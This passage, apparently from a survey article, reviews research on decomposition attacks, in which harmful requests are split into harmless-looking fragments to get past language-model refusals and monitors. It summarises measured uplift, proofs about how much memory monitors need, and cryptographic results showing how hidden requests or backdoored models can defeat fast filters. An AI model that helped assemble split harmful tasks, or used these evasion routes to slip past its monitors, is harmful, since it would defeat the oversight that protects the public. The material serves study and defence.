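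| Weak model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 6.0 |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. Mistral 7B had the highest success rate with Opus's help, but Llama 2 70B's success rate improved the most. Llama 2 13B improved little because it refused most of the requests, so an attacker's model must comply with harmful requests as well as be capable.

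In another experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, the weak model invented related harmless problems, had the strong model solve them, and used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus. The solutions were not pieces of the final script, so a monitor looking for parts of a harmful program might not recognise them.

Jones and colleagues found that using a stronger model for either member of a pair generally raised the success rate, though not in every pairing. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4 judged whether the code worked, so the figures are better evidence for the method than for what attackers can do now.

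### Measuring uplift

A success rate can be high simply because the attacker was already capable. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore define uplift as a difference:

uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone.

In the lock example, all three answers give a stranger an uplift of 7/8 but give someone who already knows two digits an uplift of only 1/2.

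Measuring uplift requires tasks that the weak model cannot do. Brown and colleagues generated thousands of multiple-choice questions and kept those that met three conditions: weak models usually got them wrong, a safety-trained model refused them, and three strong models with less strict safeguards agreed on the answer. Only 50 biology questions remained. The answer key consists of the answers the three models agreed on, so it could contain mistakes they share.

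The attacker's model, Qwen2.5-7B, performed at about the level of random guessing. It split each question, sent the parts to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. In one version of the attack, the researchers first trained it on harmless examples to split questions better. They compared both versions with direct requests and with four jailbreak methods, allowing each attack 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

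| Strong model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

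Refusals counted as wrong answers, so some direct requests scored below chance. Decomposition had its clearest advantage with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the fragments. With models that refused less, the best jailbreak often worked as well as decomposition or better.

Part of the improvement might come from the extra reasoning involved in splitting a question, even without a strong model. To check this, Brown and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B also answer the fragments itself. It got between 27.6% and 33.2% of the questions right, depending on the number of fragments. Using GPT-5's answers instead raised this by 12 to 18 percentage points in the ordinary version of the attack. On questions that a strong model would answer directly, decomposition did worse than simply asking. Both results suggest that the gain came mainly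 from the strong model's knowledge.

The uncertainty is larger than the reported margins of about two points. With 50 questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone.

### Stronger attackers gain less

The filters selected questions that a particular level of attacker could not answer, but larger models that anyone can download could answer many of them. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% correctly alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B answered 73% correctly both with and without GPT-5, so its measured uplift from GPT-5 was zero. With Gemini 2.5's help, it answered 85% correctly.

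Llama 3.1 405B appeared to benefit more, with its score rising from 34% to 71% when it used GPT-5. But its score without GPT-5 was low partly because it refused some questions. An attacker who removed those refusals would start from a higher score and would probably gain less from GPT-5. A fair baseline should therefore use the most capable and willing model the attacker could obtain.

The uplift from a given service can fall as freely available models improve, even while attackers' overall success rises. It can rise again if the strongest closed models move further ahead of the free ones. A provider would therefore have to measure uplift again after major releases by other developers.

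Public information belongs in the baseline too. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, studied a related attack in which a weak model trains on a strong model's harmless answers instead of combining them. They measured the share of the gap between the two models that this training closed:

share recovered = (trained weak model − original weak model) / (strong model − original weak model).

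If the weak model originally scores 20, the strong model scores 70 and the trained model scores 40, training has recovered 40% of the gap. On eight tasks related to chemical weapons, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of its gap to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Training on textbooks or on the weak model's own answers helped little or made performance worse, so the gain depended on the strong model. Answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus raised the share recovered to 71.1%, measured against the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

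The measured uplift also depended on the scoring method. The first result was 61.5% when scored with a checklist of technical keywords, instead of 38.8%. When Kaunismaa and colleagues inserted mistakes into good answers, the checklist detected 10.5% of them, while a method that compared the steps of two answers detected 50.9%. Scores that reward specific-sounding text can therefore overstate practical help.

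### Why biology and cybersecurity gave different results

Brown and colleagues also created 15 cybersecurity questions and found a smaller uplift than in biology. They attribute this partly to the strong models' greater willingness to answer cybersecurity questions directly, which gives attackers less reason to split them up.

This explains why decomposition offered little advantage over a direct request. It does not fully explain the smaller uplift, because uplift is measured against the weak model alone, not against a direct request. Lost context, which hampered the cybersecurity attacks of Glukhov and colleagues, may be another cause. The difference may also not hold for cybersecurity in general, because the sample is so small that each question is worth almost 7 percentage points.

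*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 253 harmful tasks involving databases, file storage and other workplace systems. Six of the agents completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given them whole, but between 42.7% and 68.3% when given them as separate fragments. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the tools, not from refusals.

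More capable models did not always carry more risk in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the records of the agents' work, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed these failures to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The baseline was a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which completed none of the tasks. But it received only the whole tasks, while the other agents also received simpler fragments that GPT-4o had prepared. The small model might have completed some of those fragments, so its score of zero may exaggerate how much an attacker needs the stronger agents.

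## What a monitor must remember to stop a decomposed task

A service that gives out any two digits of the lock's code but never all three must keep track of what it has already told the person asking. La Malfa and colleagues model this as a game between an attacker and a defender, where the defender is the model together with any monitor that decides whether it answers. They prove when the defender needs memory and how much it needs, but these results depend heavily on their assumptions.

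### A game with hidden intent

The game lasts N turns. At turn t, the user sends a request xₜ and the defender responds with yₜ, either a substantive answer or a refusal. The user has an objective, malicious or benign, that the defender cannot see.

For a malicious objective, LocalBad tests each turn and Fail tests the whole transcript. If the transcript fails, the defender scores −1 and the attacker scores 1. Otherwise, both score 0. For a benign objective, no transcript counts as harmful. A separate helpfulness score between 0 and 1 measures how well the defender served the user, with no credit for refusing a request that needed an answer.

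Defenders differ in what they can see when they choose a response:

| Defender | What it sees at turn t |
|---|---|
| Stateless | the current request only |
| Windowed | the last h requests |
| Watchman | the current request and a running summary of the history |
| Perfect recall | every earlier request and response |

La Malfa and colleagues judge each defender by its worst case. They require it to be safe against every malicious objective and measure its helpfulness by how well it serves the innocent user it helps least, so they don't need to estimate how common attackers are. They count a coordinated group as one attacker, which assumes that the defender can link the group's accounts and see their requests as a single history.

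### Why a monitor without memory fails

The argument depends on a request that is useful in one context and dangerous in another. La Malfa and colleagues call a request x ambiguous if a benign and a malicious sequence of requests both end in x at the same turn, and three conditions hold:

- In the benign sequence, answering x gives the user at least some fixed amount of help, and refusing gives none.
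- In the malicious sequence, answering x completes the harm, and refusing x prevents it.
- The request and its answer are harmless on their own.

The first two conditions must hold whatever the defender replied at other turns.

Suppose one user has found the lock's first two digits elsewhere, mentions them in an early message, and then asks for the third. Another user mentions only the colour of the door and then asks for the same digit for an innocent reason. A stateless monitor receives the same request from both, so it must answer both with the same probability p. The first user then opens the lock with probability at least p. To prevent every failure, the monitor must set p = 0, but then it always refuses the innocent user and the helpfulness score for that user is zero.

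By the same proof, a stateless monitor that answers an ambiguous request 5% of the time has at least a 5% risk of failure.

The original lock problem, in which the stranger starts with nothing, doesn't quite fit the definition, because if the service refused the first digit, giving out the third would not complete the harm. A stateless monitor can therefore protect the lock by always refusing the first digit, and still help people who want the second or third. But if it answers requests for the three digits with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, a stranger who asks for each once gets them all with probability p₁p₂p₃. That product is zero only if the monitor always refuses one of the digits, so a stateless monitor that fully protects the lock can't help anyone who needs that digit. A monitor with memory can give each person whichever two digits they ask for.

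### Why a longer window is not enough

An obvious improvement is to let the monitor see the last few requests. Kothamasu and colleagues describe Brown and colleagues' proposal, in which a buffer holds a user's last k queries and a monitor checks whether they are harmful in combination.

La Malfa and colleagues prove that no fixed window of recent requests is always long enough. For any window of h requests, consider an interaction with more than h turns. Two users send different first messages, each harmless by itself, and identical requests after that. The first message determines whether the final answer will cause harm. By the last turn it has left the window, which now contains the same requests for both users. The monitor must therefore treat them alike, and the proof for the stateless monitor applies again.

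The window in this theorem contains only the user's requests. If it also included the defender's replies, the defender could carry a warning forward by repeating a marker in every reply, and a short window would work like an unlimited memory.

The theorem shows that a failing case exists for every window length, but not how often real tasks resemble that case. A window longer than the whole interaction leaves no such gap in the monitor's memory, but a monitor that starts a new record with each conversation has one at every boundary between conversations.

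### The watchman

The alternative to a longer window is a summary that the monitor updates at every turn. La Malfa and colleagues call this a watchman. Its state after the request at turn t is

Wₜ = δₜ(Wₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where δₜ is a fixed update rule. The watchman can combine its previous state with the latest reply and request, but it cannot go back and reread the conversation.

The monitor's state has to preserve only whether the history makes an answer now unsafe. An answer is unsafe if some malicious user could turn it into a harmful transcript even if the defender refused every later request. In the lock example, giving the user a digit is unsafe when they already have the other two.

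With such a state, the policy is to refuse when an answer is unsafe and otherwise give a useful answer. This policy achieves zero failures and positive helpfulness under four assumptions.

1. **Exact separation.** The watchman never gives the same state to two histories if an answer is safe after one and unsafe after the other.
2. **Benign completeness.** Whenever an innocent user needs an answer, that answer is safe.
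3. **Refusal safety.** A transcript that consists only of refusals is never harmful.
4. **Helpfulness compatibility.** If several innocent users lead the watchman to the same state with the same request, one answer can help them all.

The safety proof uses the last substantive answer in a transcript. The watchman gave that answer in a safe state and refused everything afterwards, so the transcript cannot be harmful, by the definition of a safe state. If the transcript has no substantive answer, it is harmless by refusal safety.

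The second assumption matters most. A homeowner who has forgotten the code needs all three digits, but giving the third is unsafe because a burglar could have sent the same requests. Remembering earlier requests doesn't help, since the two histories are identical. The watchman also can't recognize the stranger who had found two digits elsewhere, because that stranger has no reason to mention them and otherwise looks just like an innocent user asking for one digit. The watchman can stop harm only if the attacker's history differs from that of every innocent user who needs the same answer.

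Refusal safety can fail too, as it did for the auditor whose refusal gave away a salary.

La Malfa and colleagues also prove that no other defender with zero failures is more helpful than the watchman in the worst case. For this result, they further assume that help adds up turn by turn, and that wherever the watchman refuses an innocent user, some attacker could reach the same state and turn any answer into harm.

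### How much it has to store

If a harmful task has m relevant fragments, an exact monitor, which refuses only and all the answers that would complete the task, may need 2ᵐ states. The proof shows that it cannot safely treat any two sets of fragments as the same. Suppose a three-digit code opens a lock, and the monitor records only that a user has one digit, not which one. One user has the first digit and another has the second. Both then receive the second digit and ask for the third. An answer would complete the first user's code, but the second user would still lack the first digit. The monitor has identical records for both users, so it must answer both or refuse both, and either decision is wrong for one of them.

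A monitor can record which of a task's m fragments have appeared using one bit per fragment, so it needs only m bits to distinguish all 2ᵐ possible states. The lock example needs three bits. A task with 20 fragments has 1,048,576 states and needs 20 bits, and a record of 1,000 fragments would fit in 125 bytes.

A smaller record may be enough if some unnecessary refusals are acceptable. A service could count the digits it has given each person and stop at two. Nobody would get all three, but a person who asked for the same digit twice would use up their allowance with only one digit. The bound of 2ᵐ applies only to monitors that classify every history correctly, so it does not apply to this counter, even though the counter keeps the lock closed.

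Recognising which requests are fragments of something harmful is therefore harder for the monitor than storing them. With no structure to exploit, checking the remembered pieces for a harmful combination can take exponentially many queries.

A large number of states doesn't make the rule hard to learn either. Suppose a provider knows the list of n possible fragments but not which combination is dangerous, and has a collection of histories labelled safe or unsafe. It can take every fragment that appears in all the unsafe histories and treat that set as the dangerous combination. La Malfa and colleagues show that

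T ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labelled histories are enough to bring the error rate on similar histories down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 fragments, about 7,400 examples give an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

This method never flags a safe history, so its only errors are failures to flag unsafe ones. If every unsafe example happened to include an irrelevant fragment, the learned rule would require that fragment too and would miss an attacker who left it out.

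### What a small error rate allows

Real monitors make mistakes. Let δ_FN be the largest probability, over all histories in which an answer is unsafe, that the monitor calls it safe. La Malfa and colleagues prove that

probability of failure ≤ N × δ_FN.

A monitor with a miss rate of 1% per turn could fail in up to 20% of 20-turn conversations. An attacker can get close to this limit by trying repeatedly. A stranger who received two digits in the first two turns could ask for the third in each of the remaining 18. If the monitor's errors were independent, the stranger would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%.

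A service that ended all access after the first such refusal would give the stranger only one try and reduce the risk to 1%. But an innocent user would then lose their account over a single false alarm.

The miss rate in the formula, δ_FN, is also much stricter than the one a provider would normally measure, because it is the rate for the worst history rather than an average over a test set. If a monitor always overlooks one rare combination, its δ_FN is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. La Malfa and colleagues construct an extreme example in which a monitor approves everything and the only unsafe history makes up a tiny share of the test data. The monitor's average error can be arbitrarily small, yet an attacker who knows the combination succeeds every time.

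False alarms appear to do less damage than misses. If δ_FP is the highest probability of refusing an innocent user who needs an answer, the monitor keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ_FP of the exact watchman's helpfulness, however long the conversation. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that monitors of long interactions should take more care to avoid misses, even if that means more false alarms. This asymmetry depends on the assumption that help adds up turn by turn. If a user needs all 20 answers to finish a project, a 1% false-alarm rate per answer means an 18% chance that a refusal spoils the project.

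### Refusing everything

If refusals always count as safe, a defender can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. This produces a Nash equilibrium, because neither the attacker nor the defender can then do better by changing its own strategy alone. A defender trained only to win against attackers may therefore end up safe but useless. La Malfa and colleagues instead propose requiring zero failures and then maximising helpfulness for the worst-served innocent user.

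Their experiments trained attackers and defenders against each other in three-turn conversations. Each role had its own small set of trainable parameters on top of the same frozen language model. For Qwen and Gemma, a separate copy of that frozen model judged the outcomes, while Qwen judged those for DeepSeek. The training included benign conversations and penalized unnecessary refusals. The table compares the original and trained defenders, both facing the original attacker. WildMosaic is the researchers' own collection, and they held back 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts from it for testing. WildJailbreak is a separate public collection.

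| Model | Test | Attack success, before → after (%) | Benign refusals, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | WildMosaic | 17.0 → 7.7 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | WildJailbreak | 15.4 → 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | WildMosaic | 63.0 → 48.5 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | WildJailbreak | 42.1 → 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | WildMosaic | 7.5 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | WildJailbreak | 6.0 → 3.8 | not reported |

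Training reduced successful attacks in every case, but this may be partly because the models became more likely to refuse in general. On WildJailbreak, Gemma's attack success fell by 5.9 percentage points while its refusals of benign requests rose by 10.5 points. A third test, AdvBench, showed larger reductions for all three models. The paper's main text treats AdvBench as unfamiliar material, but according to its appendix, 475 of the 520 AdvBench goals were in the training data. WildJailbreak is therefore the better test of whether the defence generalises.

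The timing of refusals gives some idea of what the defenders learned. An ideal defender would answer the early fragments and refuse the one that completes the task. Gemma came closest to this on WildJailbreak, where its refusal rate fell from 3% to 2% at the first turn but rose from 7% to 22% at the third. Qwen became stricter throughout, rising from 27% to 42% at the first turn and from 54% to 74% at the third.

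The experiment did not test the watchman itself, because conversations lasted only three turns and the defender could see all of them. It measured how well a model uses a complete history, not how well it compresses a long one. The gains also transferred poorly to Crescendo, the attack that escalates gradually. Gemma's defender cut Crescendo's success rate from 73% to 61%, but the changes for the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

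### How many harmful tasks can be split

The theorems apply only to tasks that attackers can divide into harmless-looking fragments. La Malfa and colleagues tried to estimate how common such tasks are. They used one language model to split about 40,000 harmful objectives from WildJailbreak into three to five smaller requests each, and a larger one to check whether the requests, read together, still expressed the original intent. Of the objectives, 15,510 (38.8%) passed this check.

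This percentage could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the judge did not check whether each request was harmless alone, so some objectives that passed may have contained a request that any filter would refuse. The test also compared only the wording of the requests, without checking that the answers would be enough to complete the task. The percentage may be too low because a better model might have split some of the 61.2% of objectives that failed. La Malfa and colleagues describe the result as a property of their procedure, not of the objectives.

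Kothamasu and colleagues avoided the first problem by designing tasks to be divisible. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 tasks for AI agents. They began with 335 neutral operations, such as querying a database or posting a message, and 101 handwritten templates that specify which steps a harmful task needs and which steps depend on others. Filling in the templates produced the tasks, which GPT-4o then divided into an average of six fragments.

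Three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe content, judged each fragment without seeing the rest of its task. They labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of fragments benign. A human check of a sample of 150 agreed with the guard models 95% to 99% of the time.

Even so, at a 3% flag rate, about 17% of six-fragment tasks would contain at least one flagged fragment if flags were independent (1 − 0.97⁶). A service that filtered every fragment might interrupt those tasks, though the attacker could reword the flagged fragment and try again.

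The agents' own refusals followed a similar pattern. Six of the seven refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks, but refused at least one part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and at least one part of 1.8% of the divided ones.

DecompBench tests agents that have no memory of earlier requests. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every fragment to imitate an attacker who uses different accounts. Only the files and databases that the agents had changed carried over. The low refusal rates therefore don't show how an agent or monitor with the full history would have performed.

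### Monitors that read the whole history

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests monitors with access to the full history. It contains about 6,200 records of conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. Its decomposition data includes 582 harmful tasks of three to thirteen requests each, 583 benign tasks, and a harder set that mixes unrelated benign requests into the harmful tasks.

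Pramod and colleagues ask when a monitor raises the alarm as well as whether it does. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window. In one example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, sets out to send it at message 25, and emails stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68.

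The table shows results for four monitors based on Gemma 4 26B. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful record a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. The other columns show results with false alarms on at most 10% of benign records.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful records flagged | First flag inside the window |
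|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole history, overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole history, agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations extracted from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Access to the history helped, but the monitor that read only the current message already did well, probably because many of these tasks contain steps that are harmful by themselves, such as sending the deceptive email. The definition that Pramod and colleagues use allows such steps, so a monitor can catch many of their attacks without combining information from several messages. This would explain why the result seems to contradict the theorem about stateless monitors. The result is encouraging for stopping attacks of this kind, but it provides little evidence about tasks in which every fragment is harmless.

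Most of the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged a user's request just before the agent acted on it, which counts as outside the window. After correcting for this, that monitor scored about as well as the one that judged actions. An early flag on an attacker still prevents the harm, so the timing score is stricter than safety alone requires. It is meant to penalise monitors that interrupt an agent before there is good evidence.

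In a second test, Pramod and colleagues created 1,644 records that match a harmful conversation up to some point, after which the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, and so did nothing wrong, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the records on most models, partly because they were reacting to how the conversation sounded.

The 10% limit on false alarms is also high. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that flags 95% of attacks and 10% of other conversations would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it found.

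Reading the full history also takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 72 messages, a monitor that rereads the whole history after every message processes 2,628 messages, compared with 72 for one that reads each message once. A monitor that keeps a running summary would avoid most of this rereading, and it might also work better. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of the growing suspicion caught the task, while monitors that were only given more history missed it.

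The benchmark is limited because one model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools. Language models also marked the message where each harm window starts, and when two of them labelled the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of cases.

### When the AI system does the splitting

Sometimes the system divides the task instead of the user. In many business systems, a language model called an orchestrator breaks one request into steps and assigns them to other agents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, study requests that sound routine but lead an orchestrator to produce a plan that breaks company policy. In one example, a user asks for live customer account figures on the board's personal devices. The orchestrator's plan is to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service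 without the data protection agreement that the policy requires.

Ahad and colleagues measure how well a plan avoids detection with a Fragmentation Score:

FS = 1 − (highest risk score that any classifier gives to any step).

If the riskiest step scores 0.3, the Fragmentation Score is 0.7. A score of 1 means no classifier found anything suspicious in any step.

Their first theorem is that a plan passes every classifier with blocking threshold τ exactly when FS > 1 − τ. This just rearranges the definition, since a plan passes when its highest risk score is below τ, and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the theorem. With a threshold of 0.5, the plan above passes because its highest risk score, 0.3, is less than 0.5, or equivalently because its FS, 0.7, is more than 0.5.

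The second theorem is that every step of an attack appears safe while the whole plan is unsafe. This repeats the definition of an attack, which requires a Fragmentation Score of 1 and a separate verifier that classifies the whole plan as unsafe. Ahad and colleagues also conclude that no better classifier of single steps could close the gap. That doesn't follow, because the Fragmentation Score depends on the classifiers in use. A better classifier might give one of the steps a high score, and the plan would then no longer count as an attack.

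Their own data suggest that this could happen. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through the plans step by step, it found a violation within a single step in all 14 scenarios. In 12 scenarios, a policy rubric applied to each step separately gave at least one step 4 out of 5, the score at which a whole plan counted as a violation. WildGuard, one of the six families of classifiers, flagged 16 of the 42 steps, although the abstract states that every step passed all six. It also flagged 7 of 24 steps in benign plans, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of plan. The Fragmentation Score used only two of the classifiers, and neither flagged anything.

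In 10 of the 14 scenarios, an ordinary-sounding request produced a plan that met all the conditions for an attack, so common filters can miss policy violations of this kind. The plan-level verifier detected all ten by definition, since a plan counted as an attack only if the verifier classified it as unsafe. A more independent check used fixed rules about data flows, such as flagging a bulk retrieval followed by a transfer outside the company. These rules flagged nine of the ten attacks and none of the eight benign plans. With only eight benign plans, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 31%.

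The stronger orchestrator, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, produced violations in 10 scenarios, and Llama 3.1 8B produced them in 5. Llama's count was lower partly because it produced a usable plan in only 9 scenarios. In both cases, the whole plan existed before any step ran, so a monitor could check the combination without remembering anything. The provider lacks this advantage when a user sends fragments one at a time.

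## When checking for harmful combinations is computationally infeasible

A monitor that stores every answer it has given must still determine whether those answers combine into something harmful. This is difficult when nobody has written down the rules. With written rules, the closure algorithm is fast, and so is the test for minimal unsafe sets, although Spera called that test coNP-complete.

Researchers have proved three kinds of limits on checking for harm. For some definitions of harm, no algorithm is always right. For some models, a filter cannot recognise harmful requests if it runs much faster than the model. A monitor that can submit combinations to a harm test, without knowing how the test works, may need exponentially many checks. Each limit depends on assumptions that a real provider can sometimes avoid.

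### Definitions of harm that no algorithm can apply

Suppose a user asks for a program, and the provider wants to judge it by what it does when run. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) represent programs as Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs behave harmfully and others don't, so no filter can classify all of them correctly.

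The lock example shows why such limits arise. No filter can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the code 101. If a filter could, it could also tell whether any given program Q finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs Q with its output switched off and then prints 101, because this program prints the code if and only if Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell whether any given program finishes.

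Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it has repeated a state and will never finish. A filter could in principle wait that long, but one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a more general result about models that can produce any text. A filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If there is no such algorithm, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number. A filter that never passes a forbidden text must then block infinitely many permitted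 ones.

Amer and colleagues point out that their proof sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a filter that makes infinitely many mistakes might still correctly judge almost everything that users actually request. But an attacker will look for the exceptions, and Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as a field where this makes programs hard to judge in practice. A provider could accept only programs that come with a computer-checkable proof of safety, but it would then reject many harmless programs.

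Amer and colleagues also show that exact enforcement is possible when a monitor sees each action of a running program and can stop it, if an algorithm can recognise the forbidden actions. Such a monitor can stop a program from printing 101 without predicting anything. This helps a provider that runs the program on its own systems, but in a decomposition attack the finished program may run on the attacker's computer, where the provider has no control over it. Amer and colleagues do not analyse attacks that combine permitted outputs.

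Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies even to outputs of limited length. They assume that a user can ask the model to encode its answer with any reversible rule, and that an encoded forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. If the rule swaps 0s and 1s, the lock's code, 101, arrives as 010. Under other rules, any three digits could stand for 101. A filter that is given only the output, and not the rule, must therefore forbid everything or nothing.

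This result depends on hiding the rule from the filter. If the user explains the rule in the request, a monitor that reads both the request and the answer can try to decode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict impossibility result does not cover methods that use inputs and outputs together. They add that running the model may be the only way to learn what programmatic instructions will produce, but a provider already runs the model to answer the request.

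### Filters with less computing power than the model

Commercial filters have to be fast because users wait while they run. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes external filters as working under tight limits on time and computing power. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a large enough gap in computing power can defeat a filter completely.

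The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

Here n is the product of two secret primes. For example, if r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use far larger numbers. Cryptographers have long assumed that solvers have no similar shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

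In general terms, the attack locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and conceals the puzzle in the random choices that produce an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to unlock the request, but the filter does not. The theorem has the following form:

For every model M and every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a modified model M′ and a source of disguised prompts with three properties. M′ follows the requests hidden in the disguised prompts. On innocent prompts, M′ almost always behaves like M. No sufficiently fast filter can reliably tell the disguised prompts from the innocent ones.

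The theorem shows that some models, but not necessarily all, are impossible to protect with a fast external filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, stating in its summary that such systems "can never be completely safe". Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider one bad model enough in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the paper. An outside body that cannot inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works regardless of the model's internals. This is a good argument against relying on filters to supervise an untrusted developer. It is weaker for a provider that trained the model itself and can inspect the weights, retrain the model or monitor its internal activity.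 Even so, most production systems rely on separate guard models, which have no access to the main model's internal activity, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026).

The theorem also requires a large gap in computing power. If the puzzle takes about t steps, the theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε below 1. If ε were 1/2 and t were 10¹², the filter would have to take well under a million steps, whereas a filter that used one hundredth of the model's computation would take about 10 billion. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a guard model with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading commercial models, but such a difference in size is not enough by itself for the theorem to apply.

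Two variants defeat much stronger filters, including any that runs in polynomial time. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to send it hidden requests. Both work only if someone has prepared the model for this purpose, so they mainly concern dishonest developers and sabotaged training.

A further theorem covers filters that inspect the model's output. For every model, there exist a modified model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, can distinguish the modified model's harmful outputs from the original's harmless ones. But Ball and colleagues construct both the modified model and the measure of harm for the proof, and an output counts as harmful because it contains a hidden message that takes a very long time to unlock. They accept that an output filter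 is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients.

Decomposition attacks can be explained without any of these theorems. A request for the lock's second digit conceals nothing, and even a filter with unlimited computing power would classify that request alone as harmless.

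### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence is inseparable from its judgment. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use "Scientist AIs", systems designed to explain the world without pursuing goals, to check the actions of other AI systems. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the checker has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees.

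One possible reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it, just as confirming that a code opens a lock is easier than finding the code. The theorems show that this advantage can disappear in specially constructed cases. They do not show that it usually disappears, or that a model trained to exercise its own judgment would be safe. The abstract of the published version omits the claim about intelligence and judgment, and its conclusion is only that black-box access to a model is not enough.

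### When the harm test is a black box

The third limit concerns combinations directly. La Malfa and colleagues consider a monitor that stores N items and receives a new request. It can test whether any given subset of the items and the new request together complete something harmful. The monitor has to determine whether any such subset exists, and it has no information about how the test works beyond its results.

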